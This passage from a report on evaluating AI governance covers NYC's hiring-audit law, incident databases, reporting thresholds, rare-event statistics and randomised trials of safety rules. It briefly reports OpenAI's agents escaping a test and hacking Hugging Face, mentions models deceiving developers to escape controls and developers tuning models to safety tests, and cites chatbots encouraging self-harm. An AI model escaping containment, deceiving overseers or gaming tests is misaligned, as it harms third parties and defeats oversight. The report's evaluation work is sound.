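Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. Where audits disclosed enough to calculate the bounds, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. The share that could fall below 0.8 then dropped to 28%. These percentages show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on who the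 missing people were, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

The two studies' published results look quite different but need not conflict. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Much of the gap could arise because the first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so if every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half the reports would contain at least one. This comparison is rough, because the ratios are not really independent and the later sample is larger.

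Some of the audits' faults are failures of fidelity. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of audits. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law prescribes. They traced most of these cases to different interpretations of which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. On sustainability, they could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some of the other 12 employers or vendors may have skipped the second audit, but others may have stopped using the tool or posted a report that the researchers missed.

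The law would have other faults even if everyone followed it exactly. It lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company's posted audit may contain little or no information about its own applicants. Reports on software from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to include results from the same analyses. The law also lets auditors use test data when they lack enough real data, and in one case they produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The 16% of reports that used test data may show nothing about how a tool treats real people.

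The law also prescribes a measure that may not match how employers use the scores. For tools that score candidates, the audit reports the share of each group scoring above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If 12% of the men and 8% of the women reach the top tenth, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67. Better enforcement would correct the missing dates, but correcting this mismatch would require changing the rules.

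### How the city enforced the law

An evaluation should also check whether the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law, follows its own procedures. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits under the law and so has a commercial interest in its enforcement.

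If all 17 were genuine violations and included the one the agency had found, the agency caught about 6% of them. But nobody has confirmed that they were genuine, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies also came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The exercise therefore measured only how well the agency checked employers that had published one.

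The agency relied mainly on complaints to find the others, and it received very few. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Someone on the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would have depended on candidates knowing that an employer had used a covered tool, and null compliance hides this from them. The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but so few complaints were unlikely to reveal it even if it existed.

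According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency rarely used its power to look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power. The agency also had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for technical help, but it made little use of either. In CFIR's terms, part of the problem lay in the regulator's inner setting. The agency cited a shortage of resources.

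It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review bias audits more strictly and check whether employers renew them each year. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised changes may therefore improve its checks on published audits more than its ability to find employers that failed to publish a required one.

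The agency has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine. It also has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But as late as August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that compliance with the hiring law could tighten if the agency carried out the recommendations. An evaluator would need counts of inspections, notices and fines under that law before treating 2026 as a year of stricter enforcement.

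### Why an employer might keep an audit private

CFIR's outer setting helps explain why an employer might pay for an audit and then withhold it. Federal regulators and rejected applicants can use a published impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence for a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise against publishing, particularly when enforcement is weak. In a companion study, several audit firms told interviewers that clients with covered tools had commissioned audits and then declined to post them.

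Another obstacle is that software vendors often hold the data an auditor needs, while the law places its duties on employers. Less is known about what happens inside the employers, because the evidence comes mostly from auditors and a few short replies to the researchers.

The law expects job seekers to act on the information, but they rarely get that far. Students who could not find an audit report within the half hour had clicked through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, or showed how fairly the employer's human recruiters would have treated her.

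### Why the law's effect on discrimination remains unknown

None of these studies compares employers under the law with an estimate of how they would have behaved without it. Wright et al. and Gerchick et al. studied published documents, and the Comptroller studied the agency. None of them collected hiring records from before July 2023 or from comparable employers outside the city. An audit also covers only one step in hiring, and a recruiter can still reject the candidates a fair tool advances. The audits do not test for discrimination by age or disability.

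Tracking published impact ratios over time would not fill the gap, because employers choose what to publish. Suppose ten employers post audits in the first year, five with a ratio of 0.9 and five with 0.7. The average is 0.80. If three of the employers with 0.7 post nothing the next year, the average rises to 0.84 even though no tool has changed. Something like this may already have happened, since one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell search began. Nobody outside the company knows whether it was hiding the result or had stopped using the tool.

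Full compliance could also have an ambiguous effect on discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. The recruiters who took over might discriminate more or less than the tools did.

A study could settle the question by following applications through to job offers, before and after the law, at employers inside and outside the city, including those that never posted an audit. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a narrower study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how it hires them. It does not cover private employers or specify a comparison group. Connecticut has drawn on the New York law for an act that takes effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt explain that the act keeps the notices but drops the mandatory bias audits. The New York studies do not estimate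 how much the notices or the audits reduce discrimination.

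## Choosing outcome measures when serious harm is rare

The studies of New York's hiring law counted audits, notices and impact ratios because those were the records researchers could get. Evaluators of other frameworks also have to choose between measures that are easy to collect and ones that matter. The table ranks seven candidate measures from furthest from harm to nearest, and lists what besides the framework can change each one.

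| Measure | What else moves it |
|---|---|
| Documents produced | Lawyers' advice, customers' demands, software that drafts documents cheaply |
| Flaws found | Hours spent looking, testers' skill, how faulty the product is, how testers count duplicates |
| Flaws fixed | How easy the flaws are to fix, spare staff, what the firm calls a fix |
| Release decisions changed | Rivals' launches, technical delays that a firm relabels as caution |
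| Near misses | Staff's willingness to report, better monitoring, wider use |
| Incidents | Wider use, press attention, legal duties to report, changes of definition |
| Injury or loss | Wider use, users' vulnerability, medical care, other causes of the same harm, chance |

Measures near the top are available within months, but they can change without making anyone safer. A framework exists to reduce the harms measured near the bottom, but serious injuries are rare, slow to come to light and partly due to luck. The number of flaws found is more informative alongside an estimate of the share of flaws that testers catch.

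To measure whether test results change release decisions, an evaluator can ask managers to record the planned date, version and safeguards before any results arrive, and later compare the plan with the actual release. Without that record, a firm could attribute to its safety review a delay that a chip shortage caused.

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if luck or a last safeguard hadn't prevented it. For example, a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose and a nurse refuses to give it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

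### Why the count can rise as harm falls

Before a harmful event appears in a database, someone has to notice it and report it. The number on record is therefore

uses of the system × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded.

Suppose a group of firms causes 200 harmful events a year and outsiders learn of 10% of them, so 20 go on record. A new law makes reporting compulsory and leads the firms to take more care. Harmful events fall by a quarter, to 150, but half of them now go on record, so the recorded count rises from 20 to 75.

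OpenAI's recent disclosures show how much an incident count can depend on detection. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company adopted voluntarily in September 2026, covers cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. A count made in July would have missed these incidents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its model evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so it may well find more incidents next year even if its models behave better.

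Wider use also raises the count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Also by its estimate, the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share of such conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

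News-based databases gave a third result. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in one database and from 8 to 77 in another. When the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the 77 entries, three separate cases remained.

The researchers' estimates are rough because they extrapolate OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Their uncertainty calculation gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell as use grew and a 10% probability that it rose, and they could not classify the trend in the remaining 32%.

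### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI, mostly from press reports that volunteers and editors submit. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026, according to its home page. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University figures that Globaia quotes.

The editors' choices affect these numbers. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an editor describes the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. They include a cluster from Kosovo, which he found by searching back through the local press after noticing reports of AI-generated election videos there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*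 (2025) notes that editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so an evaluator should save a dated copy of the data.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger and mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The monitor's web page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined in November 2026. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so coverage of a long court case can turn one injury into several entries. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, so trends across that date are unreliable until it finishes.

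The AIAAIC Repository collects public incidents and controversies, including some that only might have caused harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reported incidents by cause and type of harm. Only 2% of those incidents arose before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, so the tracker is of little use for evaluating what happens inside a developer before a release.

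All these sources depend heavily on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that accumulated incident data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. This could bias a study of a law that covers only the largest developers, because their incidents are more likely to make the news than those of exempt firms. Comparing changes over time removes the bias only if it stays constant.

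The number of reported AI incidents may not track the amount of harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes two opposing trends in the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists may lose interest in each incident as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. Slow harms hardly appear in incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

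### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory schemes don't rely on journalists, but they cover much less. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other cases, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose large-scale risks to report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish the two sets of reports.

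California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the four qualifying events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results
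- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such duties are less common elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting, of which 27 described a required or recommended duty and 78 recorded that there was none.

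High reporting thresholds can exclude important events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An evaluator who used SB 53 reports as the outcome measure would not have counted the attack.

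A rise in reports may even mean that such a law is succeeding. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes generating evidence about AI risks as one of the law's aims. The number of reports can show whether the law is producing evidence, but it is a poor measure of whether it is making AI safer.

### Making the counts comparable

Dividing incidents by the opportunities for harm removes the effect of growing use. Suitable denominators include miles driven for a robotaxi and applicants screened for a hiring tool. The OECD reports incidents as a share of all AI news. Its website describes this share as falling, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's incident monitor, describes it as stable. But a product launch generates AI news without any extra use, so this share is not a rate of harm. There may be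 no good denominator for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't announce their failed attempts. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

Reporting incidents by severity band keeps trivial events from obscuring serious ones. The 148 recent entries in the AI Incident Database include software that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona, a moderation system that wrongly banned more than 8,000 Discord users, and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. A single total counts each of these as one incident. An evaluator should define the bands before seeing the data and report each separately. A new reporting rule also affects counts of deaths and hospital admissions less than counts of minor errors, because hospitals and coroners record them anyway. Those records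 may still miss the role of AI, and a well-publicised lawsuit could increase the number of deaths linked to AI by prompting other families to look through a relative's chat history.

Where possible, someone outside the framework's control should measure outcomes. A firm that faces fines for incidents has a reason to look less hard for them, and even a firm that wants to find them may not notice them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Data that the developer does not control can come from hospitals, insurers, police forces and customers' complaints.

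### What an absence of incidents can show

Supporters of a framework may point out that no covered firm has had a disaster. How much this proves depends on how many chances there were for one. If each of n independent trials has probability p of an event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

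(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 300 systems run for a year without a serious incident, the data are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 1% per system, according to the rule of three. If observers would have noticed only half of any incidents, the bound doubles to about 2%.

The bound is very weak for catastrophes. If twelve companies go a year without one, the upper bound on the annual risk is about 22% per company (the approximation gives 25% because the sample is small). Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 250 years for the same twelve companies. This assumes that the risk stays constant and that the companies' failures are independent. Independence is doubtful when companies use similar methods and copy each other's products. A clean record is also not evidence of the framework's effect if the companies would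 probably have had one without it.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Comparing two groups takes more events than people tend to expect. Suppose incidents occur independently at a steady rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about ¼ regardless of the mean, so the difference between the square roots of two such counts has a standard deviation of about √½, or 0.71. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a conventional two-sided 5% test, the expected difference between the square roots has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations, or 1.98.

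Now suppose a framework halves the rate, and the two groups have equal exposure. If λ is the expected number of incidents without the framework, the study needs

√λ − √(λ/2) = 1.98, so λ ≈ 46.

The comparison therefore needs about 46 expected incidents in the group without the framework and 23 in the group with it. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 352 and 282. The study needs more if incidents come in clusters, as when one faulty model injures many people, because clustering increases the variance, and doubling the variance doubles the required numbers.

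If each firm has a serious incident once in 50 years on average, a study would need 2,300 firm-years without the framework to expect 46 incidents, and another 2,300 firm-years with it for comparison. With six firms in each group, the study would last 383 years. If the whole industry would cause a catastrophe once a century without the framework, the comparison would take 4,600 years without it and another 4,600 with it.

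Small studies can also miss real effects. With 5 expected incidents in one group and 2.5 in the other, a framework that halves the rate would pass the test only about 15% of the time, so failing the test doesn't show that the framework does nothing. To assess catastrophic risk, evaluators therefore have to measure more frequent events and argue that those events are a guide to the rare one.

### When a surrogate can stand in for harm

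A surrogate outcome is an easier-to-measure substitute for the harm one cares about. One well-known surrogate that failed in medicine was a reduction in extra heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress these beats, because survivors who had them frequently were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

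Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats, which were the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and in some patients they apparently caused the fatal rhythms they were meant to prevent.

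The statistician Ross Prentice had set out a stricter condition in 1989. Applied to a governance framework, it is

P(harm | surrogate, framework) = P(harm | surrogate).

Once an evaluator knows the value of the surrogate, knowing whether the firm has the framework should not improve a prediction of harm. The surrogate must also be related to harm, and the framework must affect the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate is the share of safety tests that a model fails. The first condition fails if the framework leads developers to tune the model to those tests, or takes engineers away from the team that watches for misuse after release. The failure rate would then drop without a matching drop in harm.

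Medical researchers can check a surrogate by comparing many trials to see whether those with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on health. AI governance has no such collection of trials. For harms that occur fairly often, evaluators could start one by recording near misses and injuries in the same studies. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they can test only some of the steps that could lead to it, such as whether a safeguard stops skilled people from getting dangerous instructions. These tests are useful, but they cannot show how much the probability of the catastrophe has changed.

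### What happens when the measure becomes a target

A valid surrogate can stop being valid once people have a reason to improve their score on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

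Suppose an audit finds 10 serious flaws, which take eight days each to fix, and 40 trivial ones, which take a day each. The developer has 100 working days for repairs. At first, its engineers fix all the serious flaws and 20 of the trivial ones, a repair rate of 60%. A regulator then notices that firms with high repair rates have fewer incidents, and starts to publish the rates. The engineers now do the quick repairs first, so they fix all 40 trivial flaws and have time for only seven of the serious ones. The repair rate rises to 94%, but three serious flaws that they would otherwise have fixed remain in the product.

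The repair rate had tracked safety because careful firms tended to have high rates. Once it was published, any firm could get a high rate without being careful. Counting serious flaws separately would help here, although firms might then argue about what counts as serious. A more robust protection is to keep the measure used for evaluation separate from the one that determines fines or bonuses, and to use test cases the firm has not seen.

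### A set of measures for one chatbot

Suppose a regulator requires an outside audit of how a consumer chatbot responds to people at risk of suicide. The chatbot has 10 million weekly users. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would mean 15,000 people a week here. The evaluator could choose these measures before the rule takes effect:

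| Measure | Denominator | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits completed on the version in use | Versions released | Regulator |
| Serious flaws absent on a retest with new prompts | Serious flaws found | A second auditor |
| Releases delayed or altered after a finding | All planned releases | Regulator, from plans recorded beforehand |
| Unsafe responses | Random sample of conversations with signs of suicidal intent | Independent clinicians |
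| Unsafe responses after which another person stepped in to prevent harm | Million such conversations | Crisis services and a reporting line |
| Self-harm needing hospital treatment, and deaths, in separate bands | Million users per year | Panel using hospital and coroners' records |

Unsafe responses are the best main outcome, since they are close to the harm and common enough to count. If clinicians judge 8% of responses unsafe before the rule, about the rate that Mengesha and colleagues estimate for ChatGPT in late 2025, a sample of 600 conversations would contain about 48. If the rule halves the rate, a second sample of 600 would contain about 24. Samples of this size are just large enough for the comparison, and the chatbot has many times more than 600 suitable conversations each week. The clinicians should not know which period a conversation comes from. They should see transcripts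 without names, though removing names does not fully protect users' privacy.

Hospital cases and deaths are too rare to be the main outcome. At two confirmed cases a year, it would take 23 years to reach 46. The panel should still investigate each case or death, because if someone died after a response that the clinicians would have called safe, that would cast doubt on the surrogate.

A fall in unsafe responses could also come from a better model that the developer would have released anyway, so the evaluator needs the same measurements from a similar chatbot that the rule does not cover. She should also sample conversations about eating disorders, which the audit does not cover. If unsafe responses become rarer in conversations about suicide but more common in those about eating disorders, the developer may have moved its safety staff to the topic the auditors check.

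## Randomised trials of organisational rules

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary safety programme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. This is poor evidence that the programme works, because a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, gives a hypothetical example in which 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries and others more, by chance. Only those with fewer injuries can join, so members appear to have improved after adopting the methods, even when each is compared with its own past.

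A randomised trial avoids selection bias by using a lottery to assign the rule to firms. On average across all possible draws, E(Y₀ | D = 1) equals E(Y₀ | D = 0), so the selection bias is zero. Suppose half of all firms are careful and would have 2.5 incidents a year without a framework, and the other half are careless and would have 5. The framework prevents a fifth of incidents at both kinds of firm. A lottery puts roughly equal numbers of careful and careless firms in each group, so the group without the framework averages 3.75 incidents a year and the group with it averages 3. The difference of 0.75 is the framework's average effect.

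The lottery also tends to balance things nobody measured, such as how much each chief executive cares about safety. An unlucky draw can still put more of the careful firms in one group. Large imbalances become less likely as the number of firms grows, and a correctly calculated confidence interval accounts for the chance of an imbalance.

### Assigning whole teams by lot

A company can't easily apply a review rule to one engineer and exempt a colleague who works on the same code. Researchers therefore often randomly assign whole teams, offices or firms, which they call cluster randomisation. But projects from one team share a manager, tools and habits, so a team's twentieth project adds less information than the first project from a new team.

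Let m be the number of projects per team, σ² the variance of the outcome, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two projects in the same team. Adding up a team's m outcomes gives a total with variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the team's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 600 projects in 30 teams of 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 600 projects carry as much information as about 207 (600/2.9) independent ones.

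Adding teams increases the effective sample much more than adding projects to existing teams. Doubling the number of projects in each of the 30 teams would raise the effective sample from 207 to 245, while doubling the number of teams would raise it to 414. With 30 teams, the effective sample could not exceed 300, however many projects each team supplied.

An analyst who ignores the clustering will also find effects that don't exist. In this example, she would understate the standard error by a factor of √2.9, or 1.7. If the rule did nothing, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 25% of the time.

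### Lotteries for rules that will reach everyone

Managers may be unwilling to withhold a rule from half their teams permanently. In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the rule, in a random order. A company might introduce a review in one more division every two months and compare the divisions that have it with those still waiting. The analysis has to adjust for time, because most of the data under the rule come from later months. If the company's models were improving anyway, that improvement would look like an effect of the review in a simple before-and-after comparison.

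An encouragement design leaves the rule voluntary and randomises something that makes people more likely to follow it. Suppose a regulator offers a free audit to 100 firms chosen by lot from 200. Sixty of those firms have an audit, compared with 20 of the other 100. Six months later, the firms with the offer average 4.2 serious flaws per system and the others 5.0. The offer reduced flaws by 0.8 and raised the share of firms with an audit by 0.4, so the estimated effect of an audit is

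−0.8/0.4 = −2 flaws per system.

This holds if the offer affected flaws only by leading to audits, and if it did not discourage any firm from having one. The result applies to the firms that the offer persuaded, not to those that would have had an audit anyway or that refused a free one. Because the offer persuaded only 40% of firms, the trial needs about six times as many firms as one in which every firm follows its assignment.

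A regulator that can't inspect every firm can choose at random which ones to visit. The firms it doesn't visit form the comparison group, and no firm has to agree to take part in an experiment.

### Random safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, OSHA's California counterpart, used a lottery to choose which workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Many other inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so they tend to reach workplaces that were already more dangerous. Levine notes that these workplaces may also appear to improve afterwards, because injury rates usually drop back after a sudden rise.

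Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 firms that Cal/OSHA had randomly inspected with 409 similar firms that it had not. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the published log-scale figures, run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business. The reduction in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period they studied.

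The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that OSHA requires firms to keep, because inspectors often order fuller logs, which raises the recorded count. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

Levine compares the study to a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review of the study points out that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery. They had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size, and that group may have included firms that the lottery had picked but inspectors never visited. The department therefore classed the study as well-conducted and non-experimental, and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends before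 the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely. An AI regulator could avoid this weakness with almost no extra work by saving the list of eligible firms and the result of each draw.

The study also doesn't measure deterrence. If the possibility of a visit made all the firms safer, the uninspected ones benefited too, and comparing them with the inspected ones misses that part of the effect. To measure it, a regulator could randomly assign some industries or regions a higher inspection rate, announce the rates, and compare all the firms in each group, inspected or not.

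### One checklist, three results

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. Staff read it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The checklist is a useful comparison for AI governance because it is inexpensive and depends on busy professionals taking it seriously.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a stepped-wedge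 trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in random order.

| Study | Operations or patients, before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0% (checklist used in full) |

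The two changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway were not statistically significant. The checklist may still have had an effect in Ontario, since the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. But the study included more than 200,000 operations, enough to show that a halving of deaths like the one in 2009 is very unlikely.

One possible explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). The recorded changes in staff behaviour explain the results at some hospitals better than at others. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, staff were already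 taking all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and this share barely changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have improved teamwork, which the researchers could not measure, but chance or the effect of being watched could also have contributed.

Another possibility is that many Ontario hospitals ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health questioned such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had a special programme to introduce the checklist. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became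 compulsory.

Staff in Norway got much more help. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues' later analysis of three of the trial's five specialties, describes how an implementation team advised staff in the operating rooms and put up posters showing how often they used the checklist. Even so, staff in the full trial completed all three parts of the checklist in only 73% of operations, which makes Ontario's near-perfect figures harder to believe.

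The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. It randomised the order in which specialties adopted the checklist, but five specialties were too few to balance the differences between them well. Orthopaedic surgery, which had few complications, went first, so it supplied 55% of the operations with a full checklist but only 33% of those done before the checklist was introduced. After the researchers adjusted for specialty, time and how ill patients were, the odds of a complication were still about half as high with the checklist. But they did not calculate the correlation among patients within a specialty, so their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

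The measured improvements in care also seem too small to explain the result. In the later analysis, the infection rate fell from 7.4% to 3.6%, while the share of patients given antibiotics before the first cut rose only from 54.5% to 63.1%. If giving antibiotics then cuts the odds of infection by 46%, as the researchers estimated, this increase would reduce infections by only about one-twentieth. The rest of the fall must have come from other improvements in care or from bias.

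Differences between the patients probably explain part of the contrast with Ontario. About 61% of the operations there did not involve a hospital stay, and a fifth were on the eyes, so there was less harm to prevent. But this can't explain all of it, because Ontario's emergency patients, whose risk of death was above 4%, had no significant reduction either. Another large official programme had better results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 37% after a national safety programme introduced the checklist. Non-surgical patients had no similar improvement, but the programme also included other safety measures.

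Together, the studies suggest that the checklist helps when staff get training and continuing support, but by less than the first study implied. They cannot separate the effect of support from differences in patients and research methods. A trial could isolate that effect by randomly assigning some hospitals the checklist alone and others the checklist with coaching. If an AI company pilots a release checklist with a safety specialist in every team, then emails all staff requiring them to use it without specialists, it should not expect the same results.

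The timing of a trial also matters, because once every hospital has to use a checklist, none are left to serve as a comparison group. The British health service launched a nationwide checklist programme within weeks of the 2009 study.

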